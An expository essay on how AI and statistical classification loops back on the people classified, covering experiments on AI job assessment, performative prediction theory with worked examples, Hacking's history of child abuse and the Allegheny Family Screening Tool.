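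Study 3 is the most informative for looping because it had a baseline group, who described how they approach tasks with no mention of any assessment and scored an average of 5.42 for analytical thinking. The average was 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. So people adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. At least four days later, 1,138 participants came back and the researchers again assigned each of them an assessor at random. Many got a different kind of assessor this time, and their analytical scores rose if they switched from a human to an AI and fell if they switched from an AI to a human.

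Goergen and colleagues then considered an employer who accepts only candidates scoring above 6. In that case, 27% of all participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment, and other thresholds gave similar patterns. The researchers chose the threshold themselves, and no employer was involved. The 27% also counts only people who gained from AI assessment, and some people would cross any threshold by chance if they answered the same questions twice. Still, the result shows how an average shift of less than half a point can change who gets selected when many people score close to the cut-off.

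In later studies, participants had to choose between analytical and intuitive qualities by ranking eight attributes, four of each type, according to how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes, giving a total between 10 and 26. A lower total meant that a participant had presented themselves as more analytical. The ranking had real consequences because participants were competing for places in a pool of research workers.

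Study 5b used this task to test whether people's beliefs about AI were driving the effect. The researchers told one group that it was a misjudgement to think an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition, and asked them to write down why it might be able to. In this group the effect reversed. Their median total was 21, compared with 20 for people who expected a person and 19 for those who simply expected an algorithm. The reversal was small, and the instructions more or less told people which qualities to emphasise, but it is good evidence that people were responding to their idea of the AI. That idea may well change as people get used to chatbots that talk about feelings, and the direction of the effect could change with it.

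Having a person make the final decision reduces the effect but does not remove it. When the researchers said that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision, the median total was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone.

People may also work differently for an AI judge. In November 2024, Almog and colleagues paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. They told 105 of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other 103 that a graduate would. Both groups had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and could earn a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%. Neither group knew about the other.

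People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than people writing for a human (251 characters on average against 229) and spent less time on them. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests that they relied more on outside help such as chatbots. ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades than the other group's (6.05 against 6.32 out of 9), while human graders gave them slightly higher ones (5.07 against 4.97). But the human graders favored long captions, and when the researchers compared captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders preferred those written for a human.

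Almog and colleagues suspect that people wrote concisely for the human grader because they thought a human would appreciate it. If so, the writers were mistaken, since an extra 100 characters raised the grade by about one point with the human graders and only half a point with ChatGPT. As in the hiring studies, people adapted to what they imagined the judge wanted. But the graders scored captions and did not classify the writers, so the experiment shows that the choice of judge affects behaviour, not that a social category does.

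People also change their behaviour when they know that a machine will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. They told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that across five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share even when it cost them money.

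This is a problem for anyone who treats recorded behaviour as a neutral sample of what people normally do. If users of a platform know that their reports of harassment will train its classifier, they may report what they want the classifier to learn. But the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, thinks some may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The change in how participants played persisted after the researchers told them that the training had ended, which Kool sees as habit formation.

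### Whether people come to see themselves differently

Someone can describe herself as analytical to get a job without changing how she sees herself. Hacking's patients, by contrast, came to experience themselves as multiples. Klesse and de Bellis, who worked on the hiring studies, seem to disagree about which of these cases their results resemble. Klesse says that candidates "present a skewed picture of who they really are", whereas de Bellis, in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), says that "we become what we believe AI wants to see".

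The data fit Klesse's description better. In Study 3, people who moved from an AI to a human assessor became less analytical again within days, as one would expect if they were tailoring their answers to the assessor. A lasting change in how they saw themselves should have carried over to the human assessment. The studies did not measure what participants privately believed about themselves after the assessment, and Goergen and colleagues leave the long-term effects on people's lives and well-being to future research.

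Older work on advertising comes closer to addressing self-understanding. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) proposed that an advertisement chosen based on someone's online behaviour works as an implied social label, from which people infer what sort of person the advertiser takes them for. They built on earlier findings about explicit labels. In a classic study they describe in *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* (The Conversation), people who were called "charitable" after a donation were more likely to donate again.

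Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment with 188 students. After ten minutes online, they all saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" food. The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to say they would buy a voucher for the restaurant. Targeting by age and gender did not make students more likely to say they would buy one, presumably because it isn't based on what a person has done.

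Another experiment in the series gives more convincing evidence that an advertisement can change what people believe about themselves, not just what they think it implies about them. People who thought that an advertisement for a green product reflected their own behaviour felt more environmentally conscious, and were more likely to give money to an environmental cause afterwards. The donation matters because it was unrelated to the advertised product. Advertisements for outdoor goods had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors, so a label has to be plausible before people will accept it.

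No algorithm had classified any of these people. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* quotes the researchers' explanation that they only created the impression that the advertisements matched people's behaviour. The researchers expected accurate targeting to have stronger effects, but probably none on self-perception if people didn't realise that an advertisement had been aimed at them. This is a very pure case of the awareness route, which would not work for a hidden score.

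Later research has tested whether unwelcome labels have the same effect, which matters for categories such as abuser or person at risk. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020), a master's thesis, compared flattering and unflattering advertisements, with and without personalisation, and included a group that saw no advertisements. Petro found some support for the idea that unflattering personalised advertisements can temporarily change how people see themselves, but the evidence is weak, with 120 participants across five groups. Petro had expected the effect to occur because people felt watched, but found no sign of this.

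Petro also describes two interview-based studies that help explain why people might accept a label that is wrong. Hautea and colleagues found that people who looked at the interests Google or Facebook had assigned to them often assumed that surprising ones reflected something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember doing it. Eslami and colleagues found that many participants looked for reasons to justify the system's mistakes. People who do this have already partly accepted the label, although neither finding shows that they went on to act in line with it.

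In a closer test, Shang, Cutrell, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, looked at whether 20 employees of one organisation changed their minds about themselves after an AI system described them. A language model read each person's work messages and meeting transcripts from the previous 90 days and scored their communication style, for example how talkative or structured they were. The employees had already rated themselves on the same questions. They then saw both sets of scores side by side, with extracts from their own conversations as evidence.

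In 73 of 411 reviews (17.7%), the employees changed their rating of themselves. They adopted the model's score in 31 of these and chose a score between the two in the other 42. In 142 reviews, they rejected the model's score and kept their own. One participant decided that the AI was right and that they had underestimated how much they spoke. Another distinguished self-presentation from self-understanding, saying that their structured style at work was how they wanted to come across, not who they really were.

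This is direct evidence that people sometimes revise their self-descriptions when an AI system classifies them. It is less clear that the AI caused the revisions, because Shang and colleagues had no comparison group that read the same extracts without the scores, or with scores from a colleague. The model's ratings also tended to be flattering. On preciseness (being structured and concise), it rated people an average of 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves on a five-point scale. Some of the employees who decided that they had been too hard on themselves may have learned something true, while others may just have accepted a flattering rating.

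A label from a computer may affect people in much the same way as a label from a person. Petro cites two experiments, by Walther and colleagues in 2011 and by Carr and Hayes in 2019, in which participants presented themselves as having some trait, such as being outgoing, and then received feedback that confirmed it. Their view of themselves shifted to some degree whether the feedback came from another person or from a computer. This fits the objection about censuses and manuals. If AI systems have a larger effect, it is more likely to come from the number of people who receive similar labels than from the label itself.

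One experiment suggests that a shared AI system can make people's views of themselves more alike. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to rate themselves on 20 traits before and after talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Half the participants discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and the other half discussed topics such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had the model rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the ratings.

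After conversations about personal topics, participants' self-ratings moved closer to the model's, with larger shifts after longer conversations. As a result, participants also became more similar to one another. The chatbot never told anyone what they were like, so it influenced them without classifying them. There may also be a simpler explanation. If the model rated itself highly on attractive traits, anyone who just felt better about themselves after a pleasant conversation would also have moved closer to its ratings. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted until the next day.

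## A mathematical model of predictions that change what they predict

Most experiments on AI judges record how people behave after a single announcement. But when a company retrains its classifier every month, people react to each model, and engineers train the next one on data that include those reactions. Whether this cycle settles down is a mathematical question that economists were asking long before anyone built a classifier.

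In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it was about. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe an answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters change their minds after reading it. A curve can show the result that each possible forecast would produce, with the forecast along the bottom of the graph and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. The forecast equals the result wherever the curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a pollster who publishes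 the forecast at that point will be right.

Public forecasts can therefore be accurate even when people respond to them. But the curve may meet the diagonal more than once, in which case more than one forecast could be accurate. If voters like to back a winner, forecasts that a candidate will get 20% or 70% of the vote might each come true if published, so an accurate forecast would not show that voters had preferred that result beforehand.

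### The basic definitions

Standard machine learning theory assumes that the data stay the same whichever model an institution uses. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption and named the resulting field performative prediction. Their framework has six main ideas:

- Distribution map, D(θ): the data that turn up once the model θ is in use. A distribution gives every possible data point and how common it is, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters.
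- Loss, ℓ(z;θ): how wrong the model is about one data point z, such as a post with its label. Squared loss is the square of the gap between the prediction and the outcome.
- Performative risk, E[ℓ(z;θ)] with z drawn from D(θ): the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces. E means "the average of".
- Performative stability: a model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces.
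- Performative optimality: a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- Repeated retraining: engineers put a model into use, collect the resulting data, train the best model for those data, and start again.

A company can check stability by collecting data under its current model and seeing whether another model would fit that data better. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that optimality is much harder to establish, because the company would have to know how people would respond to every model it could have used instead.

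The basic framework also assumes that people have no memory and respond to each model as if it were the first. Hacking's patients were different, since by the 1980s many of them had heard about earlier patients. Researchers have extended the framework to populations whose history matters, but the simple version is enough to show how feedback can settle down or grow.

### A worked example

Suppose a company publishes a single number, θ, for how talkative it expects its users to be on average, on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Users read the number and respond so that their average becomes 10 + εθ. If ε is positive, they conform to the announcement, and if it is negative, they move away from it. The company uses squared loss, and the prediction with the lowest average squared loss is always the average of the data. So each time the company retrains, it announces the average that followed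 its last announcement:

| Users' response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 (conformity) | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | approaches 20 |
| ε = −0.5 (avoidance) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | approaches 6.67 |
| ε = −1.2 (strong avoidance) | 0 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.88 | swings ever wider |

The stable number is the one that retraining leaves unchanged, so θ = 10 + εθ, which gives θ = 10/(1 − ε). Each round multiplies the distance from this number by ε. With ε = 0.5, the stable number is 20, and the distance from it halves each round. With ε = −0.5, the stable number is about 6.67, and the distance also halves, but the announcement is alternately too high and too low. With ε = −1.2, a company that started at the stable number, about 4.55, could stay there, but from any other starting point the error grows by a fifth each round.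 If ε is 1, no stable number exists, and every retraining adds 10.

In the conformity case, the company ends up with an accurate forecast of 20. But users would average 10 if the company announced 0, so half of the talkativeness it measures is a response to the announcement. The company cannot see this in its final data, which all come from users who saw a number close to 20.

In this example, the stable number is also optimal, provided that the announcement does not affect how much users differ from one another. If v is the variance, which measures those differences, the performative risk is (θ − 10 − εθ)² + v. The squared term is zero at the stable number and positive everywhere else, so the stable number has the lowest risk.

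### When retraining settles down

The central theorem in the field, which Perdomo and colleagues proved, gives a condition under which repeated retraining always converges to a single stable model:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε on average. The distance moved is the least average amount by which the data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Sensitivity ignores the direction of the response, so users with a response of −1.2 have a sensitivity of 1.2.

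The other two symbols describe the loss. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values. If γ is large, it takes a big change in the data to move the best model far. β measures how much a change in a data point can alter the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is why the condition requires this number to be below 1. For squared loss in the worked example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1, which matches the table.

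Applying the theorem requires knowing ε, which experiments like those on job applicants do not measure. They compare people who expect an AI with people who expect a human, whereas ε describes how people's behaviour differs between two versions of a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss estimating the effect of predictions from records that include each person's signs, prediction and outcome. This can work if the institution has randomised some predictions. If the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of the signs, it may be impossible to separate its effect from that of the signs themselves. They also stress that the effect depends on reach. A traffic service with millions of users can move traffic far more than a small competitor.

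The theorem may not apply to classifiers that use a threshold. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.8, a tiny change in its model could move thousands of similar posts from 0.79 to 0.81. The platform would then remove them all, and their authors might abruptly change their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that thresholds can break the theorem's sensitivity assumption in this way, and that few researchers have studied the problem.

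There may then be no stable model. Suppose an app publishes the probability that a road will be busy, and drivers avoid the road whenever the number is 0.5 or more. Any such prediction empties the road and any lower one fills it, so no single number fits the data it produces. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large family of learning methods leads to a stable mixture of models, however people respond. In the road example, the app could choose at random between 0.49 and 0.51, and the road would be busy half the time. This mixture is useless to drivers, but it counts as stable because even the best single prediction for the pooled data, 0.5, would be only slightly more accurate.

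Even when a single stable model exists, it can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once feedback is even slightly stronger than the theorem allows, the search belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists think no algorithm can solve efficiently in every case. The search can also be expensive in practice. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that putting a new model into use often costs far more than collecting more data.

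Retraining can still converge when feedback is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a version of retraining in which engineers add a penalty for large predictions. In the worked example, a penalty of the right size would halve every announcement. With ε = −1.2, the company would then announce 0, 5, 2, 3.8 and so on, approaching 3.125. This number is badly wrong, because users who see it average 6.25. But the company knows the penalty and can correct for it. The second change, from 5 to 2, is −0.6 times the first, from 0 to 5. Doubling −0.6 to undo the halving gives ε = −1.2, so the company can calculate the true stable number, 4.55, after two retrainings.

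Hardt proves much more general results of this sort, all of which assume that the model does not influence some part of the outcome, called the "stable signal". For example, if clicks on a video depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays it and 10% on its quality, suitable retraining can still end up ranking videos by quality, although it may not recover the absolute numbers. It is an open question whether social categories have an equivalent of video quality. Harassment might have features that stay the same whatever a classifier does, but the results assume such a signal, so they cannot be used to show that it exists.

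### When the best model is not stable

The stable and optimal announcements are different if an announcement also changes how much people vary. In the example of the company with ε = 0.5, suppose that users become more alike as the announced number rises, so that the variance is 100 − 2θ (for θ below 50). At the stable number, 20, the performative risk is 60. If the company announces 24, users average 22, so the announcement is 2 too high and adds 4 to the risk. But the variance falls to 52, so the total is only 56. The company gets a lower average loss by publishing a number it knows is too high. This number is optimal but unstable, since retraining would move it to 22, then 21, and back towards 20.

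Kehrenberg and colleagues give a more abstract example, in which the loss is z(θ² + 1) and the average of z is the square root of a₁θ + a₀. On any fixed set of data with a positive average, the best choice is θ = 0, so 0 is stable. But if a₁ is positive, a slightly negative θ lowers the average of z. With a₀ = 2, a₁ = 1 and θ limited to between −1 and 1, the stable model has a risk of 1.41, while the optimal model, with θ at about −0.14, has a risk of 1.39.

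Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing loss. "Learning" means fitting the current data better, and "steering" means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or otherwise suits the institution. A falling error rate could come from either. If a platform's model of its users' interests gets more accurate, the platform may have learned those interests better or narrowed them. Retraining alone does not optimize for steering, because it treats the latest data as given, but it can still change people.

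### Changes that the model only partly causes

People also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

A share αₜ of the data comes from an outside distribution Pₜ, which may change over time but does not depend on the model. The rest depends on the model as before. The convergence condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest outside share at any time. This condition is easier to satisfy because people who ignore the model weaken the feedback.

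In the worked example with ε = −1.2, suppose a quarter of the data come from people who never see the announcement and who average 10. The overall average is then 10 − 0.9θ, and retraining converges to about 5.26 instead of producing ever-larger swings. If an unrelated fashion raises the outsiders' average from 10 to 14, the stable number moves to 5.79, although nobody has changed how they respond to the announcement. A regularly retrained model can follow the outside world when it changes slowly, but when it fluctuates quickly, the latest data are a poor guide to the next round.

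This describes social classification more realistically than the basic framework does. It also means that a drifting category is weak evidence of looping. Engineers who have to retrain a harassment classifier every month might have to do so because users are responding to the classifier, or because of elections, new slang and an influx of teenagers.

### People who adapt to a rule

The theory so far describes how much people respond but doesn't explain why. Strategic classification, an older line of research, assumes that people know the rule and change their signs when they would gain from doing so. Someone whose original signs are x will show the signs x′ that maximize f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f is the benefit of the resulting decision and c is the cost of the change.

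The school district flags pupils who log in to the homework website fewer than three times a week. Suppose that avoiding the flag is worth 2 to every pupil and that each extra login takes effort worth 0.8. A pupil who would normally log in once needs two more logins, which take 1.6 in effort, and will make them. A pupil who would never log in needs three, which take 2.4, and won't bother. The flag now misses the pupils who would normally log in once or twice, who are most of those it was meant to catch.

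The district could raise the threshold to five. Pupils who would normally log in three or four times would find it worth adding the missing logins, and those who would normally log in twice or less would give up. This restores exactly the division the district first intended, but genuinely interested pupils now have to make pointless logins to prove their interest. Economists and computer scientists call this extra effort required of deserving people a social burden.

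The assumptions require everyone to know the classifier, calculate perfectly and respond in the same way, whereas the job applicants Goergen and colleagues studied were guessing what would score well with an algorithm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that these assumptions produce unrealistically abrupt responses, and that stable models can cease to exist if even a small fraction of people do not behave strategically. Performative prediction avoids assumptions about motives. Instead, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, it assumes that people's responses vary smoothly with the model.

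The model also covers cases where nobody is trying to game the prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare two examples. In the first, a family buys books because a model treats the number of books at home as a sign that a child will do well at school, which is a case of Goodhart's law. In the second, drivers all take the route that an app recommends. They only want to get home, but by all taking the same route they make the app's prediction wrong.

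### Five places where a decision can feed back

"The data changed" can mean many things. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, follow a decision through the whole system, from the people who turn up to the records that engineers use for training. They found five places where it can feed back:

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
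|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who turns up | People with foreign accents stop using a speech recogniser that misunderstands them. |
| Individual | the trait itself | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions. |
| Feature | the signs of the trait | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score. |
| Model | which cases enter the training data | A lender finds out about repayment only from people who got a loan. |
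| Outcome | the result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. |

The individual loop comes closest to what Hacking described, because the decision changes what people are like. In the model loop, the lender's picture of borrowers may become distorted even if nobody changes, because the lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily will record more of its crime.

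Individual and feature loops can be hard to tell apart when people respond on purpose. A college applicant may study harder and become better prepared, or take coaching that raises only the test score. The college sees a higher score either way. Pagan and colleagues found that researchers often model such changes as real improvements when they are studying only the visible signs.

They also simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and new users were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 and stayed near that level. In the individual loop, recommendations pushed users' interests to opposite extremes. In the feature loop, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the error disappeared as the platform collected more clicks.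 The simulations show that a system can settle into either a fair or an unfair state, but because their starting values were invented, we can't use them to estimate how common each result is.

### The signs, the link and the meaning of the label

A harassment classifier might start making more mistakes because the signs people show have changed, for example because users have moved to another platform or adopted a coded spelling. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call a change in the signs alone covariate shift. Their example is a hospital triage system that affects which patients arrive and when, while the same symptoms still indicate the same illnesses.

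The link between signs and outcome can also change, which is called concept shift. "Concept" here means this statistical link, so the term does not imply that anyone has redefined a category. For example, a hospital may give extra care to patients with a high predicted chance of returning. If the care works, patients with the same signs as before are now less likely to come back, and the model's predictions look wrong because the hospital successfully acted on them.

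*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) gives a formula for a harmful change of this type, in which stress from a bad prognosis makes a disease more likely to progress. If the original probability of progression is p, a pessimistic prediction raises it to (1 − a)p + a, where a measures the strength of the effect. With p = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the risk rises to 0.6. The patient's recorded signs stay the same but now go with a higher risk of progression. In strategic classification, people first change the signs that the classifier uses, although this gaming can also weaken the link between signs and outcomes.

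The meaning of the label may also change. Suppose annotators marked 300 of 1,000 posts containing a certain insult as harassment last year, and 600 of 1,000 this year. Users may be using the insult more viciously, in ways the classifier cannot detect. Or the posts may be much the same, and annotators may now regard as harassment what they used to regard as rudeness, perhaps because the platform had been removing such posts. The engineers would get the same numbers and train the same model in either case.

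Standard theory covers changes in the signs and in the link. It can record a change in meaning only as a change in the link, because a data point consists of signs and a recorded label, and the loss measures how far predictions are from the labels. The calculation does not cover whether the labels still identify harassment or whether the company should have changed its definition. Similarly, in the taxonomy of five feedback loops, a recommendation can change how interested someone is in politics but not what counts as being interested. These models therefore include nothing that corresponds to the last condition of the three-part test, that people's changes make it necessary to revise the content of the category.

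A performatively stable model can thus be accurate about a badly chosen category. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence people, but that such predictions are often undesirable. Suppose that psychiatrists in the 1980s had expected seventeen personalities per patient, and that patients had continued to show seventeen on average. The psychiatrists' expectation would have been performatively stable, since updating it on new patients would not have changed it. Believers and sceptics could still have disagreed about whether the patients had the disorder before they were diagnosed.

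## Abuse: from Hacking's history to risk scores for families

In mathematical models of feedback, a label's meaning is fixed, but the history of "child abuse" is largely one of people changing what the label covers. Hacking chose it as an example because most of the changes took only about thirty years and because the category is moral as well as scientific. His account ends in the 1990s. Since 2016, a county in Pennsylvania has used a statistical model to score families reported to its child protection hotline, so we can now ask whether the process he described also occurs through software.

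### From cruelty to the battered child

Nineteenth-century reformers campaigned against cruelty to children. Their first formal organisation, the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, began in 1874 as an offshoot of an animal protection society. Much of what they fought would now count as child abuse, but Hacking argues that they had a different category in mind. They saw cruelty as something poor people did, and they did not speak of children "at risk". They never treated the cruel parent as a special kind of person for doctors to study. Sexual offences against children fell under other laws, and nobody connected them with cruelty. By 1910 the cause had faded, and infant mortality and juvenile delinquency took its place.

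X-rays brought the subject back. Radiologists had seen small children with healed fractures that nobody had reported, and had described a syndrome, but no one dared to write that parents were beating their babies. In 1961 a group of paediatricians in Denver, led by C. H. Kempe, announced the "battered child syndrome". It covered children aged three and under, and with babies no one could claim that the parents were only punishing them. The group later said that they had avoided the broader term "physical abuse" because they expected conservative colleagues to reject it.

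From the time the category was introduced, doctors described abusers as ill and thought that many had been abused as children. Hacking points out that this second belief now generates its own evidence, though he does not say it is false. Abusive parents can be expected to say that they were abused, because this explains their behaviour and partly excuses it. A belief about a kind of person affects what those people tell the experts, as it did with patients who stopped reporting voices to avoid a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

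American politicians wanted to keep child abuse separate from poverty so that both liberals and conservatives could support action. Walter Mondale, who led the Senate drive for a national law, called it "a political problem, not a poverty problem", and President Nixon signed the law in 1974. Hacking was uneasy about this separation and cited a study of deaths from abuse and neglect, which found that the children who died were poor.

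The category soon widened. In the 1960s it covered physical abuse and neglect, and sex was marginal or absent. Hacking suggests that the change may date from 17 April 1971, when Florence Rush spoke about sexual abuse at a conference of radical feminists in New York. The public began to connect incest with child abuse after a cover story in *Ms.* magazine in 1977. He warns against relying too heavily on such dates, since the 1956 novel *Peyton Place* already used "child abuser" in a sexual sense. Once the connection was made, "incest", which had meant intercourse between relatives, came to include fondling and touching. Child prostitution mostly stayed outside the category, although a Canadian report of 1984 found that most of the child prostitutes it studied suffered severe violence. Hacking's tentative explanation is that fears about the family shaped the category, and child prostitution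 happens outside the family.

Official counts of abuse and neglect in the United States grew from about 7,000 victims in a 1967–68 survey to 1.1 million cases reported by agencies in 1982 and 2.4 million in 1989, of which the agencies confirmed 900,000. But the survey counted only physical attacks and injuries. The 1982 figure covered far more, and only about 70,000 of its cases fell under physical abuse or neglect. As far as anyone could tell, deaths from abuse and neglect stayed roughly constant. Hacking took this as evidence that physical abuse had not become much more common and that the new programmes had not done much to reduce it.

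### Seeing one's own past as abuse

The new category also changed how adults understood their childhoods. Hacking distinguishes two experiences. Many people had always known that a relative had done something terrible to them, and could now talk about it. Others had not experienced what happened to them as abuse at the time, but later came to see it that way. For example, a woman might remember an uncle's behaviour as odd and unpleasant, and decide thirty years later, after reading about abuse, that he had abused her and that this explained why she found it hard to trust people.

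Hacking was more interested in this second experience. No later description alters what the uncle did, but the woman now has a different past in the sense that matters for her idea of herself, because she believes it formed her in ways she had not known about. Her consciousness, in Hacking's phrase, is "not raised but changed". One could say that the event was always abusive and she has finally recognised it, or that it was not evil at the time, though it would be wrong to do the same thing now. Hacking calls these the two extreme options and does not choose between them.

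The choice affects statistics. Diana Russell, who surveyed women in San Francisco, held that women were recognising what had always been abuse, and she used interviewers specially trained to notice it. She found that 54% of the women had been sexually abused before adulthood, counting indecent exposure by strangers. Reputable American surveys gave figures for girls ranging from 6% to 60%, partly because they counted different things. The researcher C. K. Li objected that an interview can turn into persuasion. He described a cycle in which research creates experts, experts find cases, and the cases justify more research. Hacking identifies this cycle with looping.

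Hacking was wary of applying the category to the distant past. Around the beginning of the nineteenth century, the explorer Alexander Mackenzie, aged 48, married a girl of 14. The British age of consent was then 12. A modern writer has called him a racist and a child molester. Hacking accepted the first description, since Mackenzie thought white people superior and would hardly have denied it. He rejected the second because there was no evidence that Mackenzie forced himself on the girl or exploited her much differently from an older woman.

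### Real acts and an unstable category

Hacking thought child abuse was real. In a 1991 essay, he wrote that people do many of the same vile things to children as they did a century earlier, while the definitions of abuse have changed constantly. His book contrasts child abuse, of which there are innumerable cases, with satanic ritual abuse, an idea that caused a national scare in Britain around 1990. An official inquiry spent six years examining every public allegation in the United Kingdom and found no evidence for any of them. The idea had serious consequences even though there were no cases.

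Hacking doubted that cases of child abuse have enough in common to be the subject of a science. He saw no underlying pathology that sets people who abuse children apart from everyone else. In a passage from *Rewriting the Soul* that Tsou quotes, he suggested that research, intervention and the public's reaction to both may keep changing the concept, leaving no stable object for experts to know about. This claim is easier to accept for the whole category than for its parts, since doctors can study broken bones in two-year-olds without settling whether a shouted insult counts as abuse.

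Hacking also describes a case in which doctors thought they had found an objective test for abuse. In 1987, two paediatricians in the north-east of England used a physical sign, anal dilation, to diagnose sexual abuse in 121 children within about five months. Courts and social services separated many of the children from their parents, and a public outcry followed. By July 1988, 98 of the children were back home. The official inquiry supported almost all of the diagnoses, so the test may not have been especially inaccurate. Hacking objects that the doctors based their diagnoses on this sign alone, although according to the research they relied on, it should form only part of an assessment of the whole family.

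By the three-part test, this history is good evidence that the category changed people and weaker evidence of a complete loop. Many people came to reinterpret their childhoods in a similar way. Even people whom nobody had classified became more careful. By 1985, men in Portland, Oregon, were being advised never to touch a child in public. But the largest revision to the category, the addition of sexual abuse, came mainly from campaigners, and the Denver doctors said they had always planned to take it up later. Neither group was responding to a change in abusers or in abused children. People who spoke out about their own past probably did lead experts to revise their picture of abuse, but Hacking's history is not enough to separate their influence from the campaign's.

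### How the Allegheny tool scores a family

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives reports of child maltreatment from the public and from people the law requires to report it, such as teachers and doctors. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, state staff first sort the reports. If a report alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. Most reports allege neglect instead, and a county call screener recommends whether to investigate them.

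The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, is used only in this second group of decisions, so it does not affect whether the county investigates what the law calls abuse. According to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, the neglect cases range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene. But the legal distinction between abuse and neglect differs somewhat from the everyday one. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, 9% of the reports in the second group included an allegation of physical maltreatment and 2% an allegation of sexual abuse or exploitation.

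The tool works in the following way:

1. The screener reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool.
2. The tool retrieves county records about the children, parents, other members of the household and the alleged perpetrator. They cover earlier reports, courts, jail, other public services and the child's birth. Race is not an input.
3. For each child in the home, a statistical model estimates how likely it is that, if the county investigates, a judge will order the child's removal within two years.
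4. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 by comparing it with estimates for children in older records. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%.
5. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If it is 18 or more and the children are not all in their late teens, the screen shows a "high risk" label instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

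There is also a "low risk" label, which comes with a recommendation to close the case. The county has changed the cut-offs several times. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

A judge's removal order is an imperfect proxy for serious danger to a child. Some abuse never comes to light and so never leads to a removal, and a judge may remove a child who could have stayed safely at home with more help for the family. The county does not always distinguish the two. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines the proxy as a judge's order within two years, but the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" in that period.

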